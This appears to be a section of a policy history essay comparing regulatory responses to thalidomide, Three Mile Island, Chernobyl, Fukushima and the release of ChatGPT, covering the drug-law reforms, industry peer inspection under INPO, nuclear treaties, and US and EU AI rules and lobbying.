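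Cohen similarly said that Congress could have responded to the disaster by simply passing a bill against thalidomide, but that the law it did pass depended on clauses people had already spent months negotiating. He had worked hard on one about good manufacturing practice, which also had no connection with the birth defects.

Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, a critical study from the American Enterprise Institute, also argue that the new requirements would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide. They are right about the efficacy clause but too sweeping about the law as a whole. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the agency drafted some provisions to prevent another such disaster. The law ended automatic approval. Companies had to report on animal tests before they tried a drug on people, and doctors running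 trials had to supervise them personally and, with some exceptions, get patients' consent. Rules like these could have prevented some of the ten or so thalidomide births that followed from Merrell's trial. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, so the animal tests were a weaker safeguard.

The previous major drug law also followed a disaster, and its remedy fitted that disaster better. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a useful drug against infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and had tested the mixture for taste and colour but not for safety, which was legal. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) counts 107 deaths from the elixir. A reform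 bill had been before Congress since 1933, and it became law in June 1938 with a requirement that companies test new drugs for safety before selling them. The Act also went well beyond the disaster, regulating cosmetics and medical devices and setting standards for food.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists a more extreme mismatch. Mad cow disease, which spread when British farmers fed cattle the remains of other animals, had nothing to do with genetic engineering. But in the years after people began to catch it, opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in much of Europe, and several governments banned them. It is hard to prove that the disease caused this opposition. If it did, a shock can help any campaign that the public associates with the same general fear.

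### Why the law lasted

Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not act on its application within 60 days. The 1962 law ended this automatic approval, so the company had to wait until the FDA approved the drug. The law also shifted the burden of proof. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, but the government had to prove that a drug didn't work. Under the new law, companies had to prove both safety and effectiveness. Delay can help a business when a regulator has to build a case against it, but not when the business needs the regulator's approval before it can sell anything.

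The FDA already had staff, laboratories and decades of experience, so nobody had to build an agency before public attention faded. The strongest companies also had limited reason to fight the law. Time magazine expected it to hurt their weaker competitors but make little difference to them, because their standards were already high.

The law's efficacy rule also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938. About 4,000 were still on the market. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and thirty panels of six experts examined some 16,000 approved uses. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the panels found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then spent years in hearings and lawsuits with the manufacturers. By 1984 it had nearly finished, and it concluded that about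 a third of the drugs from that period did not work. The rule therefore addressed a widespread problem, although the public had been frightened by the harm thalidomide caused rather than by ineffective drugs.

The medical profession did not always support the law. In 1973 California's delegates to the American Medical Association wanted the association to seek the law's repeal. The association voted in 1974 to press for changes, but the law remained in force.

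### Fewer new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known criticism of the law in 1973. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he weighed the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market against the loss of good drugs that never reached it. Companies introduced an average of about 42 entirely new medicines a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary in a libertarian magazine, reports that Peltzman blamed the law for halving the number of new drugs and doubling the cost of developing them. He found no fall in the share of new drugs that were ineffective, and he estimated the net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

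A comparison of the years before and after 1962 cannot easily separate the law's effects from those of other changes. Drug companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide whatever Congress did, and discoveries might have been getting harder to make. The FDA's review also suggests that many of the drugs in the earlier, higher count were useless, and that the raw fall from 42 to 16 therefore overstates the loss. This doesn't refute Peltzman, who had tried to allow for such drugs. The law probably did some harm, but how much is still disputed. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that it has caused six decades of avoidable deaths, far more harm than the drug itself.

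Policymakers gave these studies an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive. This may be partly because the harm from thalidomide was easier to see. Newspapers could photograph a child injured by the drug, but patients and their families would not have known when a death could have been prevented by a drug that nobody developed.

### An injury from abroad

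Sputnik and thalidomide both came from abroad, but thalidomide did not set off a race because the news was about injuries rather than a rival's technological lead. American politicians were not worried about falling behind Germany in sedatives, and making more of them faster would have protected nobody. West Germany was also an ally, which may have helped prevent a race. The obvious response was to strengthen the FDA review that had kept the drug off the American market. Kelsey's refusal to approve it made that easier, since Congress could give the FDA more power without having to explain why it had failed. West Germany and Britain, where the drug had been on general sale, also brought in reforms, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*.

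Fear of falling behind other countries entered the debate later, as an argument for faster approval. Wardell and Lasagna compared the arrival of new drugs in Britain and the United States and complained of an American "drug lag". The dispute over whether Americans were waiting longer than patients elsewhere lasted until 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviews and the agency promised to meet deadlines. More than half of the products the FDA approved between 1980 and 2022 had a special designation or used a faster route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Some of those routes accept indirect evidence that a drug works, but companies still need FDA approval before they can sell it.

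## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Congress could give the FDA more power in 1962 without having to explain a failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, was in a worse position in March 1979 because it had licensed the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania only thirteen months before the reactor partly melted down. The accident did no measurable harm to physical health, but it frightened the electricity companies into inspecting one another's plants, which they still do. Seven years later, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive dust across Europe. Governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted two treaties within five months of the explosion.

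### A stuck valve

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps at Three Mile Island stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, but nuclear fuel stays hot long afterwards and needs a constant supply of water. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam. It then stuck open, but the control room instruments showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before anyone realised.

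No gauge at Three Mile Island showed whether water still covered the fuel. The operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which looked too high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that would have saved the reactor. About half of the fuel melted, but engineers didn't discover this until years later.

Very little radiation got out. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people in the surrounding area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 a year. The accident still frightened people. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. Some NRC officials wrongly believed that hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and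 small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

### The Kemeny commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate it, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny commission (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) reported at the end of October. It estimated that the radiation would cause 0.7 extra cancer deaths in a population where about 325,000 people would die of cancer anyway. The worst effect on health was severe but brief mental stress. The commission put the financial cost at $1–2 billion.

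The commission also tried to work out how close the accident had come to catastrophe. Even if the fuel had melted through the reactor vessel, the building and the rock beneath it would probably have held in most of the radioactivity. The commission could not be sure of this, and it judged that the accident had already gone too far to be tolerable.

The commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment. The operators had turned a small fault into a serious accident, but their training was poor and their written procedures were confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Operators at another plant had made the same mistake with the emergency cooling in 1977, without serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, had urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. An NRC inspector spent five months trying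 to interest his own office in the 1977 incident. He finally got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners one week before Three Mile Island.

The Kemeny commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first. Some of its rules made little sense. The agency concentrated its design reviews on equipment labeled "safety-related", but neither the valve that stuck open nor the valve behind it had that label. The first lacked it because the second could block the flow, and the second lacked it because the first was in front of it.

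The Kemeny commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave the chairman more power, which is close to what the GAO, Congress's auditor, advised in *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*. Most of the Kemeny commission's members also broadly favoured a moratorium on building reactors, but they disagreed about the conditions and did not recommend one.

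Most of the practical changes came under powers the NRC already had. It tightened the rules on training and staffing, required better instruments, opened an operations centre staffed day and night, and made companies rehearse emergencies several times a year. It also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme begun in 1977. Some critics thought the agency stayed too close to the industry. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's polemic, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

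### How the companies inspect each other

The industry's own response was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body in Atlanta that the electricity companies fund and govern. The best outside description comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered whether oil companies should copy it. INPO's system then worked like this:

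1. About every two years a team of around 20 people inspects each plant. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection.
2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site. It looks at management, maintenance and training as well as machinery, and watches operators handle simulated emergencies.
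3. The company receives a confidential report and replies with a plan to fix each problem. INPO checks the results later.
4. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and shows them the grade of every plant. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown.
5. The companies' joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads the ratings and charges less to insure the plants with the best ones.

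INPO developed some of this later. The grades, for example, grew out of indicators that it first showed to chief executives in 1983, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

INPO has no legal authority over its members. It can suspend a company, which would then have trouble getting insurance, but as of 2007 it had never done so. It relies mainly on embarrassment and on the NRC's power to close plants. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and held meetings for more than two years without getting a satisfactory response. The NRC then ordered the plant to close, and when the company proposed a plan for reopening it, an INPO panel condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost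 their jobs. After that, companies took INPO much more seriously.

The NRC's closeness to INPO led it to cut back some inspections and publish fewer safety notices. The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the agency had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. On about twelve occasions in two years, it had also decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public may not have learned of those problems.

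American plants have become much more reliable. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had about six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, while by 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had none. Stricter NRC rules and the companies' wish to sell more electricity must account for some of the improvement. INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the 1977 incident had happened, found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

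### Why they paid for it

The companies began setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before anyone told them to. Histories usually date INPO to December 1979, two months after the Kemeny report, but the report already mentions the "recently created" institute. INPO's chairman, William Lee, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a public meeting that the idea went back to April and May 1979, according to the commission's transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). The companies knew by then that a presidential commission was at work and that new rules were likely, so their decision was not entirely free of government pressure.

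After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC made other companies shut down and modify their Babcock & Wilcox reactors, including three belonging to Duke Power, and granted no new operating licences for eleven months. A company that ran its own plant perfectly could still lose its business because of a bad operator in another state. "We now clearly understand our interdependence," said Lee, Duke Power's president. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from this shared fate and reports that before the accident each company had operated in isolation.

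Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, gives a more specific reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, every reactor owner has to contribute if damage claims at any one plant exceed its insurance. That made the companies each other's insurers. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, far less than a plant was worth, so the owners' fear of losing their licences was probably a stronger motive.

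Cooperation was also fairly easy for electricity companies. Most had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing competitors' engineers around, and there were few enough companies to meet in one room. The oil spill commission noted that oil companies had more secrets to protect and were worried about breaking antitrust law. AI companies are more like the oil companies, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

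INPO's budget grew from an initial $11 million for 1980 to $99 million by 2010. According to Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, INPO has outlasted eight changes of president, and every American electricity company with a nuclear plant still belongs to it. But new companies now want to build small reactors of unfamiliar types, and many of them have no plants to lose. As of April 2026, only one of the nine in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The NRC was also planning fewer inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry had a strong safety culture.

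### The reactors nobody ordered

People often blame Three Mile Island for ending the construction of new reactors in the United States. The oil spill commission wrote that the reaction to the accident had kept the nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. The NRC did not approve another new reactor until 2012.

But the decline had begun well before the accident. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 1980 that higher fuel prices had led people to use electricity more carefully, so companies lowered their demand forecasts and cancelled or delayed new plants. Nuclear orders tended to be the most recent, so they were cancelled or delayed first. Three months before the accident, Business Week wrote of the nuclear industry that "one by one, the lights are going out". Baumgartner and Jones thought the outcome was settled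 by 1974.

The Three Mile Island accident probably hurt plants that were already under construction. In 1979 the United States had 72 operating reactors and another 92 with construction permits. Companies must have finished at least 32 of those 92, because the country had 104 working reactors in 2010, but they abandoned many others. New safety requirements made unfinished plants slower and more expensive to complete, at a time when interest rates were very high. Without the accident, companies might have finished some of the plants they abandoned. But they had almost stopped ordering new plants before the accident, so it can't explain that decline.

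### An alarm in Sweden

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a badly run safety test. It had no containment building like the one that held in the radioactivity at Three Mile Island, and it burned for days. About 30 people died within three months, according to AI Impacts, and scientists still dispute the World Health Organization's estimate of about 9,000 later deaths from cancer. The authorities moved about 116,000 people out of the area in 1986 and later resettled about 210,000 more.

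The Soviet government did not at first announce the accident or warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, set off radiation alarms. The Swedes first suspected their own plant but found no leak. They worked out from the wind that the radioactive dust had come from the Soviet Union and asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long. The government kept playing down the accident, and its experts gave a full account only in late August, at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna.

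The Soviet Union's silence after the Chernobyl accident gave diplomats a specific problem to fix, as slow messages had during the Cuban missile crisis. No treaty had required the Soviet Union to tell other countries about the accident. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had embarrassed himself by the delay, and in a television address on 14 May he proposed an international warning system.

The IAEA was ready to act. It belonged to the United Nations system, the Soviet Union was already a member, and it had both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties. After Three Mile Island, its experts had also written voluntary guidelines on helping other countries in a nuclear emergency, published in 1984, and on reporting releases that might cross a border, published in 1985. Governments had shown little interest in making these guidelines binding, but in the summer of 1986 negotiators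 turned them into two draft treaties in about four weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September.

### What the treaties require

A third treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, followed in 1994. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the old Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe.

| Treaty | What governments must do | What they remain free to decide |
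|---|---|---|
| Early Notification (1986) | Tell the IAEA and any country at risk at once about an accident whose radiation may cross a border and matter for safety there, and keep supplying information | Whether a release is serious enough to report, and whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons |
| Assistance (1986) | Answer promptly when another country asks for help | Whether to send any help |
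| Nuclear Safety (1994) | Have safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and report regularly to the other members for review | Which technical standards to adopt, and how to act on other members' criticism |

None of the three gives international inspectors the right to enter a nuclear power plant to check its safety, and none includes penalties. The 1986 treaties would not have prevented Chernobyl, because they dealt with what happened after the explosion. They were easy to sign because they required almost nothing of governments. They are still in force, however, and representatives of their members held an eleventh meeting in Vienna in 2022.

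The companies that run reactors looked further into the causes. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, modeled on INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive describes WANO as a way for the industry to share good practice and lessons. WANO sends teams of engineers from other countries to review plants and keeps their reports confidential. It is voluntary and cannot order a plant to close, but it got Soviet and Western engineers into each other's control rooms before the Cold War ended, which no treaty had done.

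Like Sputnik, Chernobyl was a shock from a rival country, but it led to cooperation. The accident gave Western countries no reason to fear falling behind the Soviet Union. Some countries gave up on nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its plants. The Soviet Union slowed its own reactor construction.

### The same rating, a weaker result

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Like Chernobyl, the accident is rated 7, the highest level on the international scale of nuclear events. It did not lead to a new treaty as Chernobyl had, so severity alone does not explain whether an accident leads to one.

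The 2011 Fukushima accident led to an IAEA action plan that September, which encouraged governments to invite safety reviews but did not oblige them to. IAEA head Yukiya Amano had suggested that the agency check one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, but governments left this out of the plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination and that older ones be upgraded towards the same goal where practicable. Other members, including the United States and Russia, opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the conference called to consider it adopted a non-binding declaration instead. A capable institution and a written proposal were not enough to secure a binding requirement.

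One reason is probably that the 1986 treaties already covered the most obvious gap, and Japan informed the IAEA within hours. Most of the harm also stayed in Japan or blew out over the Pacific, and governments elsewhere could tell voters that their own countries did not face tsunamis. The remaining changes would have cost money and reduced governments' control over their own plants.

The comparison is imperfect because a rating of 7 covers every accident above a certain size. Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material as Fukushima, and far more of it fell on other countries. AI Impacts cites an estimate of about 130 eventual cancer deaths from Fukushima, compared with thousands from Chernobyl. Fukushima shows that a top rating does not guarantee a treaty, but a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might still have produced one in 2011.

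Fukushima had larger effects within countries. In 2012 Japan created a new nuclear regulator, independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan also shut down all its reactors and has since restarted some. Germany decided to close its plants permanently and shut the last of them in 2023. In 2014 the European Union strengthened its binding safety rules and required its members to review one another's plants on a chosen topic every six years. But construction continued elsewhere. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, observed soon after the accident that the worldwide trend was still towards expansion.

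Three Mile Island is further evidence that severity doesn't explain which accidents lead to lasting safety institutions. It rates only a 5 on the International Nuclear Event Scale and released very little radiation, but INPO, the industry body founded after it, conducts more intrusive plant inspections than any that governments agreed to after Chernobyl or Fukushima. The American companies had a regulator that could close their plants and good reason to think that one more accident would put them out of business.

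## The release of ChatGPT: new rules and new investment at once

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Unlike nuclear companies after Three Mile Island, AI companies had no reason to fear closure, because the chatbot had injured nobody and no American agency licensed such products. The most obvious danger for OpenAI's rivals was falling behind. Over the next year, companies bought far more computing power for AI, while governments issued a presidential order and an international declaration, set up two testing institutes and reached a political deal on a European law. By December 2026 the European law was in force, but the presidential order no longer was.

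ChatGPT was a capability shock, but specialists were less surprised than everyone else because OpenAI had been selling access to similar language models since 2020. The release made one free and easy for the public and politicians to use. The shock was domestic for the United States, but for Europe it came from an allied country, and European governments soon worried that they had no company like OpenAI.

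### The rush to catch up

Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023 it announced a further investment, which newspapers put at $10 billion, and two weeks later it added OpenAI's technology to its search engine. Google had built chatbots but kept them from the public. It announced one, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and on 8 February the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion. On 14 March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and a smaller company, Anthropic, released its chatbot Claude. The Chinese company Baidu presented its own chatbot two days later.

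The spending is clearest in the accounts of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for large AI models. Its data-centre business took in $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, $47.5 billion the following year and $115 billion the year after. But total capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta stayed at about $150 billion in 2023, partly because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses, and then rose to about $230 billion in 2024. The companies seem to have moved money towards AI first and increased their budgets later.

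This growth began before ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing behind the largest models had been growing four- or fivefold a year since 2010. But Nvidia's sales broke visibly from their earlier trend, and within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release Google changed its policy on releasing chatbots. ChatGPT seems the best explanation for both changes.

### What people argued about

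Public debate about AI also grew. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were primarily about AI. They sorted the pieces by whether the main argument concerned a present danger, such as biased facial recognition, a hypothetical or existential danger, or no danger at all. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, with the largest increase in those about present dangers.

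Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces and politicians wrote 14. None of the politicians wrote about long-term risks, and most of their pieces did not argue that AI was risky. This suggests that Swedish politicians were not leading the debate on AI's dangers, though the sample is small. The three coders also divided the articles among themselves, so nobody can tell how often they would have agreed. Bruinsma and colleagues think the important decisions were being made at the European level.

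*Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) studied policy documents and media articles about AI in the European Union and found an emphasis on cybersecurity, education, harms that grow with the scale of use, and the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions. The last of these is a concern about falling behind, which governments can address as easily by building data centres as by passing rules.

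The people calling for safety measures disagreed as well. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company in July. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues replied that people should concentrate on the harms AI was already causing. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they kept building larger models.

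### Promises and a presidential order

Washington had few detailed safety proposals ready. Most proposals in the pre-ChatGPT federal strategy documents that Schiff analysed were for research, data access, and training skilled workers. The documents often presented even privacy and transparency as ways to make consumers more willing to use AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured an agency to license the most powerful models. Congress held many hearings but did not create one.

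President Biden therefore used measures that did not need Congress. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary promises to the White House to test their models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks.

On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had reached that threshold. The order also encouraged AI development, for example by telling agencies to help attract foreign specialists and give researchers more access to computing.

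Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes to test new models. Britain built its institute from a task force it had set up that spring, and the American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards. Neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand a model from a company.

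### A gap that Europe already knew about

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, so software that screened job applicants would face strict rules but a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model did not clearly fit this scheme, because other companies could build it into either product.

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out this gap in a consultation in August 2021. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, raised the question in November. France developed a proposal in 2022. The Council agreed on its text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text applied some of the rules for high-risk AI to general-purpose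 systems but left the Commission to decide the difficult details later. The governments could not have worked out this position in six days, so ChatGPT had almost no influence on it.

The European Parliament had also been discussing general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, but ChatGPT intensified the debate. In March 2023 the two members in charge of the bill proposed a high-risk label for systems that wrote complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. In June Parliament adopted a narrower plan, with separate duties for "foundation models", which companies can adapt to many uses. Their developers would have to show how they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to summarise the copyrighted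 material in their training data.

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal in December 2023. It divided general-purpose models into three groups:

- Developers of any general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
- Developers who release a model under an open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".
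- Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect them from attackers. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Uuk argues that ChatGPT made an already known gap in the law "politically impossible to ignore". He works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these rules, so he has an interest in showing that early warnings mattered. The dates support his main point, since officials were already working on the problem. But ChatGPT probably changed the content of the rules as well as speeding them up. The December 2022 text postponed the hardest choices, and the deal a year later included separate duties for the models themselves. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably have mentioned general-purpose AI and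 left most of the details to the Commission.

The thalidomide scandal had similarly strengthened Kefauver's drug bill, but Congress passed that law within three months of the front-page story. AI companies, by contrast, had a year to lobby over the European rules.

### What the lobbying changed

The best figures on that lobbying come from *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns to limit corporate influence in Brussels. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Companies and trade associations took part in 84, civil society groups in 12 and academics in one. Members of Parliament reported 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with industry. The busiest month was March, when the members in charge of the bill proposed the high-risk label. Altman toured European capitals that spring and said OpenAI would stop operating in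 the EU if it could not comply, a threat he later withdrew.

Meetings show only that companies had access, so comparing their demands with the final law is a better way to tell whether they got what they wanted. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material, and they at least partly lost, since developers must publish a summary of their training data. The companies largely won on independent evaluation. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and in October 2023 the negotiators were considering regular outside audits for the most capable models, but the final law allows developers to do the required evaluations themselves.

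It is less clear which companies had the most influence. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, argues that EU lawmakers resisted large American companies until June 2023 and then gave way to small European ones. Wang thinks the European companies had better access through their own governments, gave officials information they trusted more, and appealed to the EU's wish for technological independence. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks lawmakers retreated earlier, when Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk after the lobbying in March.

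Both accounts agree that the French company Mistral AI was important. It launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, one of its advisers and a former French digital minister, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The rules survived in a weaker form.

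The release of ChatGPT strengthened both the demand for AI regulation and the opposition to it. The investment boom that followed produced Mistral, a promising European AI company, and this gave the French government a reason to resist the rules.

### What remained by December 2026

| Response | Form | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary promises | No agency enforces them |
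| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Presidential order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joint statement | It led to more summits but no treaty |
| British AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Part of a government department | It continues as the AI Security Institute |
| American AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Part of a standards agency | The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
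| EU rules for general-purpose models, agreed December 2023 | Binding law | The Commission can enforce them |

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the goal, and his officials followed it with an action plan in July.

The British institute survived a change of government in July 2024, when the Labour Party replaced the Conservatives, who had founded it. Labour renamed it in February 2025, days after a summit in Paris. The institute has kept testing models, but it dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work to concentrate on crime and national security, including the risk that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons.

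The American institute changed its name in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre could still test models for dangerous abilities if the companies agreed, but it was now also instructed to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It has survived a change of government, but is less clearly a safety institution than before.

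The EU has also delayed parts of its AI Act. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. They took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI would have started. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys, according to the Council's *Artificial Intelligence*.

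The amendments left the duties for general-purpose models in place but weakened an existing duty to make sure that staff understand AI. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore slightly too generous in saying that they rolled back nothing already in force. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the responsibilities of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the general-purpose rules. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on a model from another firm in the same corporate group.

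So the EU delayed much of the plan it had before ChatGPT and kept the part it had added largely in response. This does not mean that rules written after a shock are more durable, because the high-risk rules depended on technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. For the general-purpose rules, the Commission needed one office in Brussels and a code of practice. It published the code in July 2025, after nearly a thousand companies, experts and other interested parties had helped draft it.

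### Why the law outlasted the order

A president could cancel Biden's order with a signature, but changing the AI Act required a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and the agreement of most national governments. That process took eight months even for a delay that many companies and governments wanted. Repealing the general-purpose rules would require the same process and face stronger resistance.

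The European rules also came with a body to enforce them, the AI Office. It had 145 staff in July 2026, according to an official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). More than twenty companies have signed the code of practice, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and have presumably spent money to comply with it. Meta refused to sign, and Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Biden's order had no comparable structure. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office.

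Legal form only partly explains the difference, however. The EU had a law partly because its politicians had wanted one before ChatGPT, while Congress did not turn Biden's reporting requirement into a statute in the fifteen months it had. The order also faced a harder political test. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and the party won. European voters also moved to the right that year, but Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission had proposed the AI Act, kept her job. An American law might have been harder to remove than the order, but a hostile administration could still have declined to enforce it.

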